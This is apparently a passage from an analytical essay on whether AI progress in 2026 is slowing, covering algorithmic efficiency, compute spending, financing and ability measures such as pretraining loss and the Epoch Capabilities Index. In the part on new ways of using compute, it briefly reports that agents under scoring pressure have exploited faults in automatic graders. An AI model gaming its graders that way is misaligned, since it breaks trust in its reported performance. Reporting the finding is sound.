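That conclusion assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, which Ho and colleagues acknowledged they could not test. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study led by Ho, had judged the effect of scale on efficiency gains to be negligible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues reached a very different conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), after trying to reproduce that study's estimate of a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, removed individual improvements and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested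 gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying their separate gains, because they partly overlapped.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain in the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating the trend to the compute used in 2023 gave a 352-fold gain. Balancing model size and data as Hoffmann recommended added another 3.7-fold gain. Together, these two changes made up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain the researchers could account for, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply.

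If the same share applied to the sixfold yearly gain, only 6^0.12, or about 1.24-fold, would be independent of scale. A developer with a frozen budget would then gain 0.04 points of ability in a year instead of 0.30. This is close to the worst case, since it assumes that nobody invents anything like the Transformer that year. Such an invention would help immediately at a developer's existing scale. The researchers put the Transformer's advantage at about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute, and a frozen budget would only prevent that advantage from growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an even more extreme model, in which better algorithms raise ability only while a developer has enough compute to use them.

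Other evidence suggests that spending mattered more than the sixfold figure implies. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), the training compute of the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold, far more than the estimated gains from shared methods and companies' private know-how. Better methods contributed much more to improving small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in small experiments and measured a gain of only 1.57-fold a year. Better data contributed 12-fold over the period and better model recipes 3.7-fold. They expected some gains to appear only in larger models, and noted that most of the datasets were different selections from the same crawl of the web, which developers can refine only so far.

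The large-scale figures are uncertain too. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated across several orders of magnitude of compute. Their study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Ho objects that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. The dependence on scale is probably real, but its size at the frontier is unknown, so the sixfold gain is a poor guide to what would happen if budgets stopped growing.

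### New ways of using compute

Pretraining, reinforcement learning and reasoning before an answer are different ways to turn compute into ability, so one can start producing gains as the gains from another shrink. Suppose that each new method adds 8 points of ability in its first year and half as much each year after that, and that researchers find a new method every two years. The total gains over six years would be 8, 4, 10, 5, 10.5 and 5.25 points. Overall progress would not fade even though the gains from each method shrink quickly, but anyone who looked only at the second year would report that progress had halved. If the second method arrived in the fifth year instead of the third, the gains would be 8, 4, 2, 1 and 8.5, and progress really would have slowed before it arrived.

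Reasoning models are the best recent example of a new curve. On Sinha and colleagues' adding task, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason, completed more than 100. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though each answer costs more. Ho and colleagues' forecast, based on data up to September 2024, slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when every model that advanced the frontier was a reasoning model.

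The same researchers also found that the yearly gain at the frontier had almost doubled, from 0.35 to 0.69 points. Their best estimate is that the acceleration began in April 2024, several months before reasoning models became common, so reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. Their method also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated datasets that had none. The finding is therefore moderate evidence that progress sped up and weaker evidence about why.

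How fast ability grows also depends on what each increase in compute is worth. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind on how AI might develop beyond human level, estimate that computing hardware improves about 1.5-fold a year per dollar, investment in it grows 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency rises threefold. Multiplied together, these give 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute. It could lead to very different rates of progress:

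| Year | Effective compute | Ability, if each tenfold increase adds 10 points | Ability, if proportional to effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 40 | 10,000 |

The third column shows linear growth and the fourth shows exponential growth. Growth could be faster still if more capable models raised the growth rate, for example by speeding up AI research. If ability doubled in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, and so on, it would become infinite after 24 months. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth and note that in finite systems, shortages and other frictions normally slow growth long before that point, producing an S-shaped curve.

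The same progress can also look linear on one measure and exponential on another. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their index predicted METR's time horizon fairly well, and that an extra 0.55 points, the usual gain in a year, multiplied the time horizon by about 7.6. A steady rise on the index therefore corresponds to task lengths growing more than sevenfold every year.

The new curves also flatten, which weakens this argument. Ord's estimates of how much reinforcement learning costs are one reason to expect this, and some ways of using more computation on each answer already yield little. When Sinha and colleagues had models answer several times in parallel and took a majority vote, the models could manage barely more steps. Reinforcement learning also needs a reliable way to score each attempt. Genewein and colleagues warn that developers may not be able to produce good tests fast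 enough, and that agents under strong pressure to score well have exploited faults in automatic graders. They also expect research to become harder, citing an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at the same pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s.

A method can still become useful after its early gains have ended, because it gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient methods cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Long reasoning that only a few customers can afford now might then be routine, even if it had stopped improving the best models. The next method is much harder to count on. The same researchers consider a fundamental change in how AI works almost impossible to forecast, and there have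 been too few such changes to show how long the next might take.

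## How much of the spending reaches the models, and whether it can continue

Blyd was right that companies would spend more in 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion, nearly three times what they spent in 2024, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of their quarterly results. But the cases for and against a slowdown both depend on how much compute developers have. Capex is a poor guide to that because a large part of it buys things other than AI chips, and only a small share of the chips are training a frontier model at any one time.

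### Capital expenditure in 2026

| Billions of dollars | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 36 | 79 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 24 | 51 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 35 | 45 | 170 |
| Meta | 19 | 35 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 8.5 | 28.5 | 90–95 |

Oracle's quarter ran from June to August, and its forecast covers the year to May 2027. Its quarterly figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026), and its forecast from Holloway's *Oracle Q1 Results* (2026). By the end of September, four of the five companies had together passed the $500 billion that Lee expected all five to exceed over the year.

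In 2025, Amazon spent $128 billion (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*) and Alphabet spent $91.4 billion (*Alphabet Forecasts 97% CapEx Surge to $175–185B for AI Buildout, Shares Fall*). Meta's spending was on course to nearly double. S&P Global puts spending on technology infrastructure as a whole at $404 billion in 2025 and $790 billion in 2026, and expects it to reach $1.2 trillion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

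Some of this spending is not for AI. Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots, semiconductors and satellites. Its cloud business, AWS, accounted for about 65% of the company's capex in the latest quarter, and AWS also rents out ordinary computing and storage. Still, AI accounts for most of the growth. Amazon's purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion over twelve months, which the company attributes primarily to AI (Newsroom America, *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%*, 2026). Meta told investors that its capex increase would support both its AI laboratory and its core business, which is mostly advertising.

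The totals also leave out some AI construction. Meta has a 20% share in data centres in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion. Its partners are therefore paying about $33 billion, which will not appear in Meta's capex. Meta will start paying rent on the data centres in 2028 and 2029. *甲骨文电话会*, 龙's account of Oracle's September call with analysts, reports that Oracle expects to spend no more than $70 billion of its own cash because some customers pay in advance or bring their own hardware.

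Higher prices can also raise capex without adding compute. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company's spending reflected higher memory and storage costs, as 陆 (2026) reported in *微软最新财报出炉*. If server prices rise by 25%, a company has to spend 25% more to buy the same number of servers.

### From the building site to the training run

AI capex pays for land, buildings, power and cooling equipment, chips and servers. Alphabet put about 65% of its technical spending in the third quarter into servers and networking equipment and the rest into data centres. Microsoft put about 75% of its capex into short-lived assets such as chips, up from half a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). This shift should bring compute sooner, because installing chips in a finished building is much faster than constructing a new one.

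The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can draw. *AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026) uses a cost estimate of $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In its latest quarter, Oracle handed over 850 megawatts of capacity to customers, with more than 300,000 AI chips. At Huang's price that would have cost $68 billion to $85 billion, yet Oracle's capex for the quarter was $28.5 billion. Cheaper equipment or customer-supplied hardware may explain some of the difference, but much of it is probably timing, since Oracle must have paid for parts of these buildings in earlier quarters. A large part of the $28.5 billion will also have gone on sites that were not yet open.

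Delays lengthen the time it takes for spending to reach the models. Microsoft cut its 2026 capital spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity it had contracted to use. 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026) reports that some of these contracts slipped into the first half of 2027. Bloomberg reported that a gas pipeline for Oracle's site in New Mexico was behind schedule, and the company was still applying for an air permit in September. Oracle said this would not affect its financial forecasts for the year.

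These delays fall short of the "Year of Delays" that Cahn predicted. Microsoft's reduction was about 3% of its forecast, and Oracle delivered nearly three times as much capacity as in the previous quarter. There was also little sign of the warehoused chips Cahn had suggested watching for. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or roughly 2.25 million a year at that pace, and that customers were "gobbling it up". Oracle reported that its AI chips were in use 97.9% of the time. Executives have an incentive to reassure investors, but these figures would be hard to reconcile with large numbers of idle chips.

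Developers divide their chips among serving customers, running experiments and training the models they will release. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving customers. Only a minority of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went to experiments, including trial runs and models that OpenAI never released.

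An invented company shows how capex can double while the largest training run grows much less:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Business other than AI | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| AI buildings and power | $25 billion | $60 billion |
| Chips that arrive too late to use | $5 billion | $20 billion |
| Chips serving customers | $25 billion | $54 billion |
| Chips running experiments | $20 billion | $30 billion |
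| Chips for the largest training run | $5 billion | $6 billion |
| Total capex | $100 billion | $200 billion |

Spending on chips for the largest run rises by only 20%. If each dollar bought 1.5 times as much compute as the year before, which is the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate for hardware, the run would be 1.8 times as large. If higher memory prices cancelled that improvement, the run would be only 1.2 times as large. For simplicity, the example ignores chips from earlier years, which would still be running.

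The company could instead move $9 billion worth of chips from customers to training in the second year. It would then have $15 billion worth for its largest run, three times as much as in the first year. This would reduce its revenue but require no additional capex. The size of the largest run is therefore partly a business decision, and a developer whose customers are waiting for capacity has a strong reason to keep that run small.

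A frontier training run that cost $1 billion would equal about 0.14% of what the four largest spenders planned for 2026, but it would depend on much more than $1 billion of capital spending. The cost of a run usually covers only the months in which it uses the chips, whereas capex pays for the chips' whole working life. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years. A three-month run would use one twenty-fourth of that time, so a $1 billion run would need a cluster worth about $24 billion, ignoring electricity and other running costs, whether the developer built the cluster or rented it.

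OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, and Oracle added 131,000 chips to the site in one quarter. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for current hardware, the added chips could together carry out about 10^27 operations in three months, more than 150 times the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3 70B. The largest sites therefore have enough hardware for a very large increase in training compute, though developers may not use it for a single run.

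### What happens if compute grows more slowly

Compute would keep growing even if capex stopped rising, because capex measures what companies add each year, while compute depends on everything they have installed. S&P Global's figures for 2025 and 2026 add up to about $1.2 trillion. If all of that bought equipment that is still running, spending the expected $1.2 trillion in 2027 would double the stock. Repeating 2026's $790 billion would increase it by 66%, and spending half that amount would increase it by a third. Counting older equipment would make all three increases smaller, and after about six years a constant budget would only replace chips as they wore out.

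More efficient use of the equipment can make up for some of the lost growth. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, separates the amount of calculation in a scaling law, which he calls logical compute, from the time and energy a developer needs to carry it out:

energy used = logical compute / efficiency

Efficiency here covers chips, software, number formats and model designs. A developer that halves the energy per calculation can run twice as many with the same power supply, and the scaling law doesn't change.

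Lu then asks what happens to the loss if a developer uses the same physical resources every year while its efficiency doubles g times a year. In the first year it performs one unit of compute. Adding up the compute over t further years gives

C(t) = 1 + (2^(gt) − 1) / (g × ln 2)

and the share of the reducible loss that remains, meaning the loss above Hoffmann's floor E, is C(t)^(−κ). The exponent κ sets how quickly loss responds to compute. Lu uses 0.063 in his main illustration, but the values that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted imply 0.154. The difference matters a great deal after five years:

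| Efficiency doublings a year | Total compute | Reducible loss left, κ = 0.063 | Reducible loss left, κ = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 89% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 85% | 66% |
| 0.75 | 25 | 82% | 61% |
| 2.6 | 4,340 | 59% | 28% |

The rate of 0.5 doublings a year resembles Moore's Law, the trend of the number of components on a chip doubling about every two years. The rate of 0.75 comes from an estimate that efficiency on an image-recognition test doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. The last row uses Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly gain in Lu's formula. Lu also cites a 280-fold fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level answers over two years, or 4.1 doublings a year, but warns that this isn't comparable because it measures the price of using a fixed level of ability.

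Lu's formula is too optimistic in one respect, because it adds up the compute of every year, as if a developer spent five years training the same model. A developer that starts a new model each year can use only that year's compute. Without efficiency gains, its loss would not fall. If efficiency doubled 0.75 times a year, the developer would have about 13 times its original effective compute after five years, compared with 25 times under Lu's formula.

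The paper argues for a way of reading scaling laws and does not test a new one. Its title overstates the argument, because developers can do without efficiency doublings as long as investors keep giving them larger budgets. The argument applies fully once budgets stop growing. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, or 1.7 doublings a year, so efficiency would have to double about every seven months to replace that growth.

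Whether efficiency could keep improving at such a rate during a spending slowdown is uncertain, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, and experiments use compute. The effect on ability depends heavily on this. Ho and colleagues' formula, and the link they found between ability and METR's time horizon, give a rough idea:

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from methods | Ability gained in a year | Doubling time for task length |
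|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 6-fold | 0.50 points | 4.5 months |
| 1.5-fold | 6-fold | 0.37 points | 6 months |
| 1.5-fold | 1.8-fold | 0.17 points | 13 months |

In the second row, methods improve as fast as before despite slower compute growth. In the third, their improvement slows in the same proportion as compute growth, measured in doublings. Going from tasks that take a person a working week to tasks that take a month requires about two doublings, which would take nine months in the first row, a year in the second and more than two years in the third. The estimates behind the table are very uncertain, but the comparison suggests that slower compute growth would delay progress mainly by slowing research.

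Energy, as well as money, could limit compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists data and energy as bottlenecks that could slow progress before 2030. In an energy shortage, companies that have already bought chips would have paid for most of the compute without being able to use it.

### Whether revenue can support the spending

The largest companies are running out of spare cash. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta (the cash their businesses generate minus capex) fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Amazon's operations brought in $168 billion over the latter year, but it spent about $211 billion on property and equipment. Alphabet and Meta also had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, although Alphabet's was partly due to a European Commission fine and the cost of building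 up stocks of its own AI chips for sale. Oracle had $125 billion of debt.

Microsoft is an exception. It still has positive free cash flow, and Hood expects this to continue through the financial year ending in June 2027, as Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*.

Ed Zitron, a technology writer and prominent critic of the AI industry, published *AI Is Slowing Down* in June 2026. Despite the title, his argument concerns revenue and financing and doesn't depend on model progress slowing. He maintains that AI needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to survive. He starts from 190 gigawatts of planned data centres, which he estimates would cost $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion. In his view, lenders were providing barely $250 billion a year in data-centre debt, when they would need to provide $500 billion to $1 trillion. He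 also sees Alphabet's $85 billion share sale as a sign that debt was getting harder to raise.

Zitron's construction estimate does not follow from his own inputs. At Huang's $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt, 190 gigawatts would cost $15 trillion to $19 trillion. More importantly, developers never build many of the projects they announce, so the total cost of all planned data centres is a poor guide to how much the industry will have to finance.

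A simpler calculation still supports his concern. S&P Global's figures for 2026 and 2027 total nearly $2 trillion. If everything bought with that money lasted six years, it would have to earn about $330 billion a year after running costs to recover the purchase price, before any interest or profit. Buildings last longer, which lowers the amount somewhat. For comparison, AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Oracle's cloud infrastructure together had revenue of about $346 billion a year before running costs, at their latest quarterly rates, and much of that revenue has nothing to do with AI. Alphabet and Meta can also recover some of their investment through advertising, which makes their returns on AI harder to see.

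Revenue is growing quickly, however. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS sales rose 39.3% in the third quarter, the fastest growth in nearly five years. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show that Azure grew 48%, and Oracle's cloud infrastructure business more than doubled. Hood said that demand still exceeded supply. Oracle's customers renewed expiring contracts for AI chips at 20% higher prices, even though most of the chips were at least four years old. If old chips continued to rent at such prices, owners would have longer to recover their costs, but prices might fall once new data centres relieved the shortage.

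AWS's growth over the year added about $52 billion to its annual revenue, almost exactly what it spent on capex in the third quarter. The comparison is harsh because most of that quarter's purchases had not yet had time to earn anything, but it shows how much AWS is relying on future growth. Jassy expects growth above 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

Cloud companies' results are also an imperfect sign that customers are benefiting, because some of their largest customers are AI developers that spend investors' money. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon both owns a stake in Anthropic and sells it compute. If an investor gives a developer $10 billion and the developer spends it on cloud services, the cloud company reports $10 billion in revenue even if no business has become more productive.

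Anthropic's own customers are better evidence, and its October filing for a stock-market listing gave the first full view of its finances. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. The loss was mostly an accounting effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that Anthropic's rising share price increased the recorded value of notes that investors could exchange for shares. The business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent over the half-year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, likewise found that revenue had begun to outrun the cost of compute.

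These results weaken the claim that AI companies cannot make money from their models, but they don't show that Anthropic can afford the compute it has committed to buy. Mowshowitz puts those commitments at roughly $800 billion. If they ran over the same period as the Microsoft contract, Anthropic would owe about $120 billion a year, nearly four times its annual revenue at the first-half rate. Zitron cites a projection of $174 billion in annual revenue by 2029, which would require growth of about 75% a year from that rate. Anthropic has grown much faster than this, although Mowshowitz notes that growth slowed in the third quarter.

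It is less clear what businesses get for the money they spend on AI. Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant for office work, had 30 million paid seats in mid-2026, up from 20 million a quarter earlier, and its daily users grew by almost half in the following quarter. Companies are willing to try the product, but counts of seats and users don't measure whether employees get more done. The AI100 panel found no sign of AI's economic impact in companies' returns.

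The usual reply is that new technology takes time to raise productivity. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1890s, but most of the productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings and workflows around the motors. Firms adopting AI may likewise have to reorganise before they benefit.

This is a good answer to people who infer from weak returns that AI is not useful, but it is much less reassuring to investors. Chips make up most of a data centre's cost and last about six years, so if customers take ten years to reorganise their work, the owners will have to replace the chips before the largest benefits arrive. Slow adoption could therefore ruin investors even if AI eventually proves very valuable.

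### How weak revenue could slow the models

If customers gain less from AI than they hoped, they will buy less of it than developers and cloud companies expected. Lenders and shareholders will then want higher returns or stop providing money, and cloud companies will order fewer chips and start building fewer data centres. A data centre takes about two years to build, so an investment cut in 2027 would not fully affect computing capacity until 2029. Models could still improve rapidly throughout 2027 and 2028 before the cut slowed progress.

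Existing contracts would delay the cuts further. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in obligations such as leases that had not yet started. Oracle had signed contracts for $664 billion in revenue it had not yet recorded, and expected about half within three years. Such contracts keep construction going when sentiment changes. They also pass risk to suppliers such as Oracle, which will receive the expected revenue only if its customers honor their contracts.

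A developer with fixed bills and disappointing revenue would have to save money. It would probably cut compute for experiments and training, because cutting the compute that serves paying customers would reduce its revenue further. Suppose it spends $60 billion on compute, split evenly between serving customers and research. If it has to save $12 billion and takes all of it from research, spending on research compute falls by 40%, while total compute spending falls by only 20%. New methods would then arrive more slowly, as in the third case in the table of task lengths above.

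Weak demand could also help research for a while. Cloud companies would have more data centre capacity than their customers wanted, and would have to rent it out cheaply. Anthropic, which had about $131 billion on hand in October, could buy much more compute per dollar after a crash, unless existing commitments tied up the money at the old prices. Developers without such reserves would have to cut back just as compute became cheap. When the chips wore out, cloud companies would have little reason to replace them if rents were still that low.

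## What the measurements of AI ability show for 2026

Companies nearly doubled their spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. Researchers have three main measures of whether models improved faster as a result: pretraining loss, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon. None shows a slowdown, and only pretraining loss shows a clear acceleration, mainly at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

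Developers rarely publish their pretraining loss, because competitors could use it to judge how good the developer's methods are. In November 2026, Pachocki released the log-perplexity of 13 models that OpenAI trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested all 13 on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. The figures below come from summaries by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the Chinese AI outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token.

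| Model | Date | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The early rate is an average over an uneven period. Most of the fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and loss then barely changed until GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That flat stretch fits reports from late 2024 that developers were struggling with pretraining.

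The ratio of seven is less certain than the acceleration, because the early slope is so small. If that slope had been 0.03 a year, the ratio would be about five. METR has since given a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Mowshowitz's newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, raises several problems with the data. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts. OpenAI may also not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 180. If one model's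 tokenizer cuts the passage into 200 tokens and the other's cuts it into 180, their losses per token are 0.9 and 1.0. Longer tokens could therefore have hidden some progress in 2024, making the early trend too flat and the ratio too high. But a change made in 2024 cannot explain a steep fall that began in 2026.

The test set also contains only code. A developer that put more code into its training data could lower this loss without improving the model's predictions of contracts or medical notes. The acceleration is probably real, but the evidence covers only one company's models and their predictions of code.

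### Anthropic's curve and what loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 research on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing his company's curve. The two companies use different test data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Anthropic's loss was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It was 0.250 for both Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Fable 5 in June, and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, then the strongest model Anthropic had released.

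Anthropic's loss fell by an average of about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fable 5.2 followed Mythos Preview by less than eight months, so the loss among released models fell at a rate of at least about 0.02 a year in 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic's loss seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the speed-up was less clear than OpenAI's.

Part of the difference is that Anthropic had no long flat period to recover from. Between mid-2024 and late 2026, loss fell by about 16% from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra and by about 15% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2. Percentages from different test sets are only roughly comparable, but the two companies seem to have made similar progress over the period. OpenAI made nearly all of its progress in 2026, while Anthropic improved more evenly.

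Anthropic's curve looks steeper with its unreleased models included. Their loss fell from 0.238 in August to 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November, or about 0.05 a year. The August model nearly matched Fable 5.2, which customers received later. A single line drawn through the released models and then the internal ones therefore makes the internal models' head start look like faster progress. METR avoided this problem in OpenAI's data by leaving out the internal model.

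Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own models show how much this matters. The scores below are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
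| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but differ by up to 22 points in ability, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores 12 points below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, not the most. Someone who followed only OpenAI's loss would have concluded that progress had stopped in 2024 and 2025, although ability rose substantially in those years.

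Loss could become less informative if developers follow Pachocki's proposal to agree on limits to loss. A developer can make its loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how it adjusts the learning rate near the end of pretraining. Customers do not pay for low loss, so they would not notice, but deliberately lowering benchmark scores would make the product look less attractive.

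Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier. He attributes the growth in ability over recent years mainly to better algorithms and thinks that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run. At the speed assumed earlier, the 131,000 chips that Oracle added at Abilene could carry out 10^26 operations in about nine days.

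Anthropic has an interest in this disclosure because it has been asking lawmakers to lower the 10^26 threshold in American AI laws to 10^25. But a company would gain little by understating its compute to regulators and the public when outside evaluators may soon check it. If Kaplan's figures are right, the size of the largest training run has become a poor guide to what capital expenditure achieves. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

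### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The index uses Ho and colleagues' method, which can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and has never taken a hard one, while a newer model scores 95% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. The newer model's scores link the two tests. If scores on both rise with ability along equally steep S-shaped curves, the old model would get about 5% on the hard test. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a point has no meaning outside it.

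To find the trend, Epoch AI drew one straight line through the ten non-reasoning models that set a record on release and another through the thirteen reasoning models that did. The frontier rose by 6 points a year among the non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and by 14 points a year among the reasoning models, from September 2024. The records since late 2025 lie close to the second line:

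| Model | Release | Score | Trend on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 157.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

Between December and June, the record score on the index rose at about 15 points a year, faster than before 2024 but about the same as in 2025. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the index rose by 27 points while OpenAI's loss series hardly changed. When loss began to fall steeply in 2026, the index kept rising at about the same rate.

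No model released between June and mid-August beat Fable 5. Claude Opus 5 came closest, with 161.6. The record had stood for 84 days when Epoch AI downloaded the data on 1 September, which is not unusual, since the record o1 set in December 2024 lasted 104 days. Epoch AI's line reaches about 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for a record-setting model released then. A best score below 166 then would be a sign of slowing.

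Anthropic's internal version of the index gives a rough idea of what happened after August. Fable 5 scored 169.9 on it, Fable 5.2 179.4 and the unreleased November model 186.3. These scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because most of Anthropic's benchmarks are internal and only loosely connected to the public data, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. The internal scale also seems to spread recent models further apart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5 differ by 29 points on it but only 21 on the public index. Shrinking Fable 5.2's lead over Fable 5 in the same proportion gives it a public score of about 169. That is no lower than Epoch AI's trend line, which rises from about 165 at the start of September to 169 at the end of November. This calculation is too crude to detect a small acceleration, but it makes a sharp slowdown in the autumn unlikely.

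The choice of models can also change the measured trend. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) plots scores from Anthropic's internal index, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws the graph, in which the recent trend is about 29 points a year. The scores also fit a single jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Separating the public index by company also changes the trend. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observed in late 2026 that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, so the industry's overall rate did not double twice.

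A more basic weakness is that the index covers only abilities that have benchmarks, and developers train their models on similar tasks. Epoch AI also looked for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, but found that a single straight line fitted the results best. On WeirdML, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. Progress on the main index may therefore overstate progress on unfamiliar work.

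Small differences between models also mean little. The 90% confidence interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the current rate.

### Time horizons

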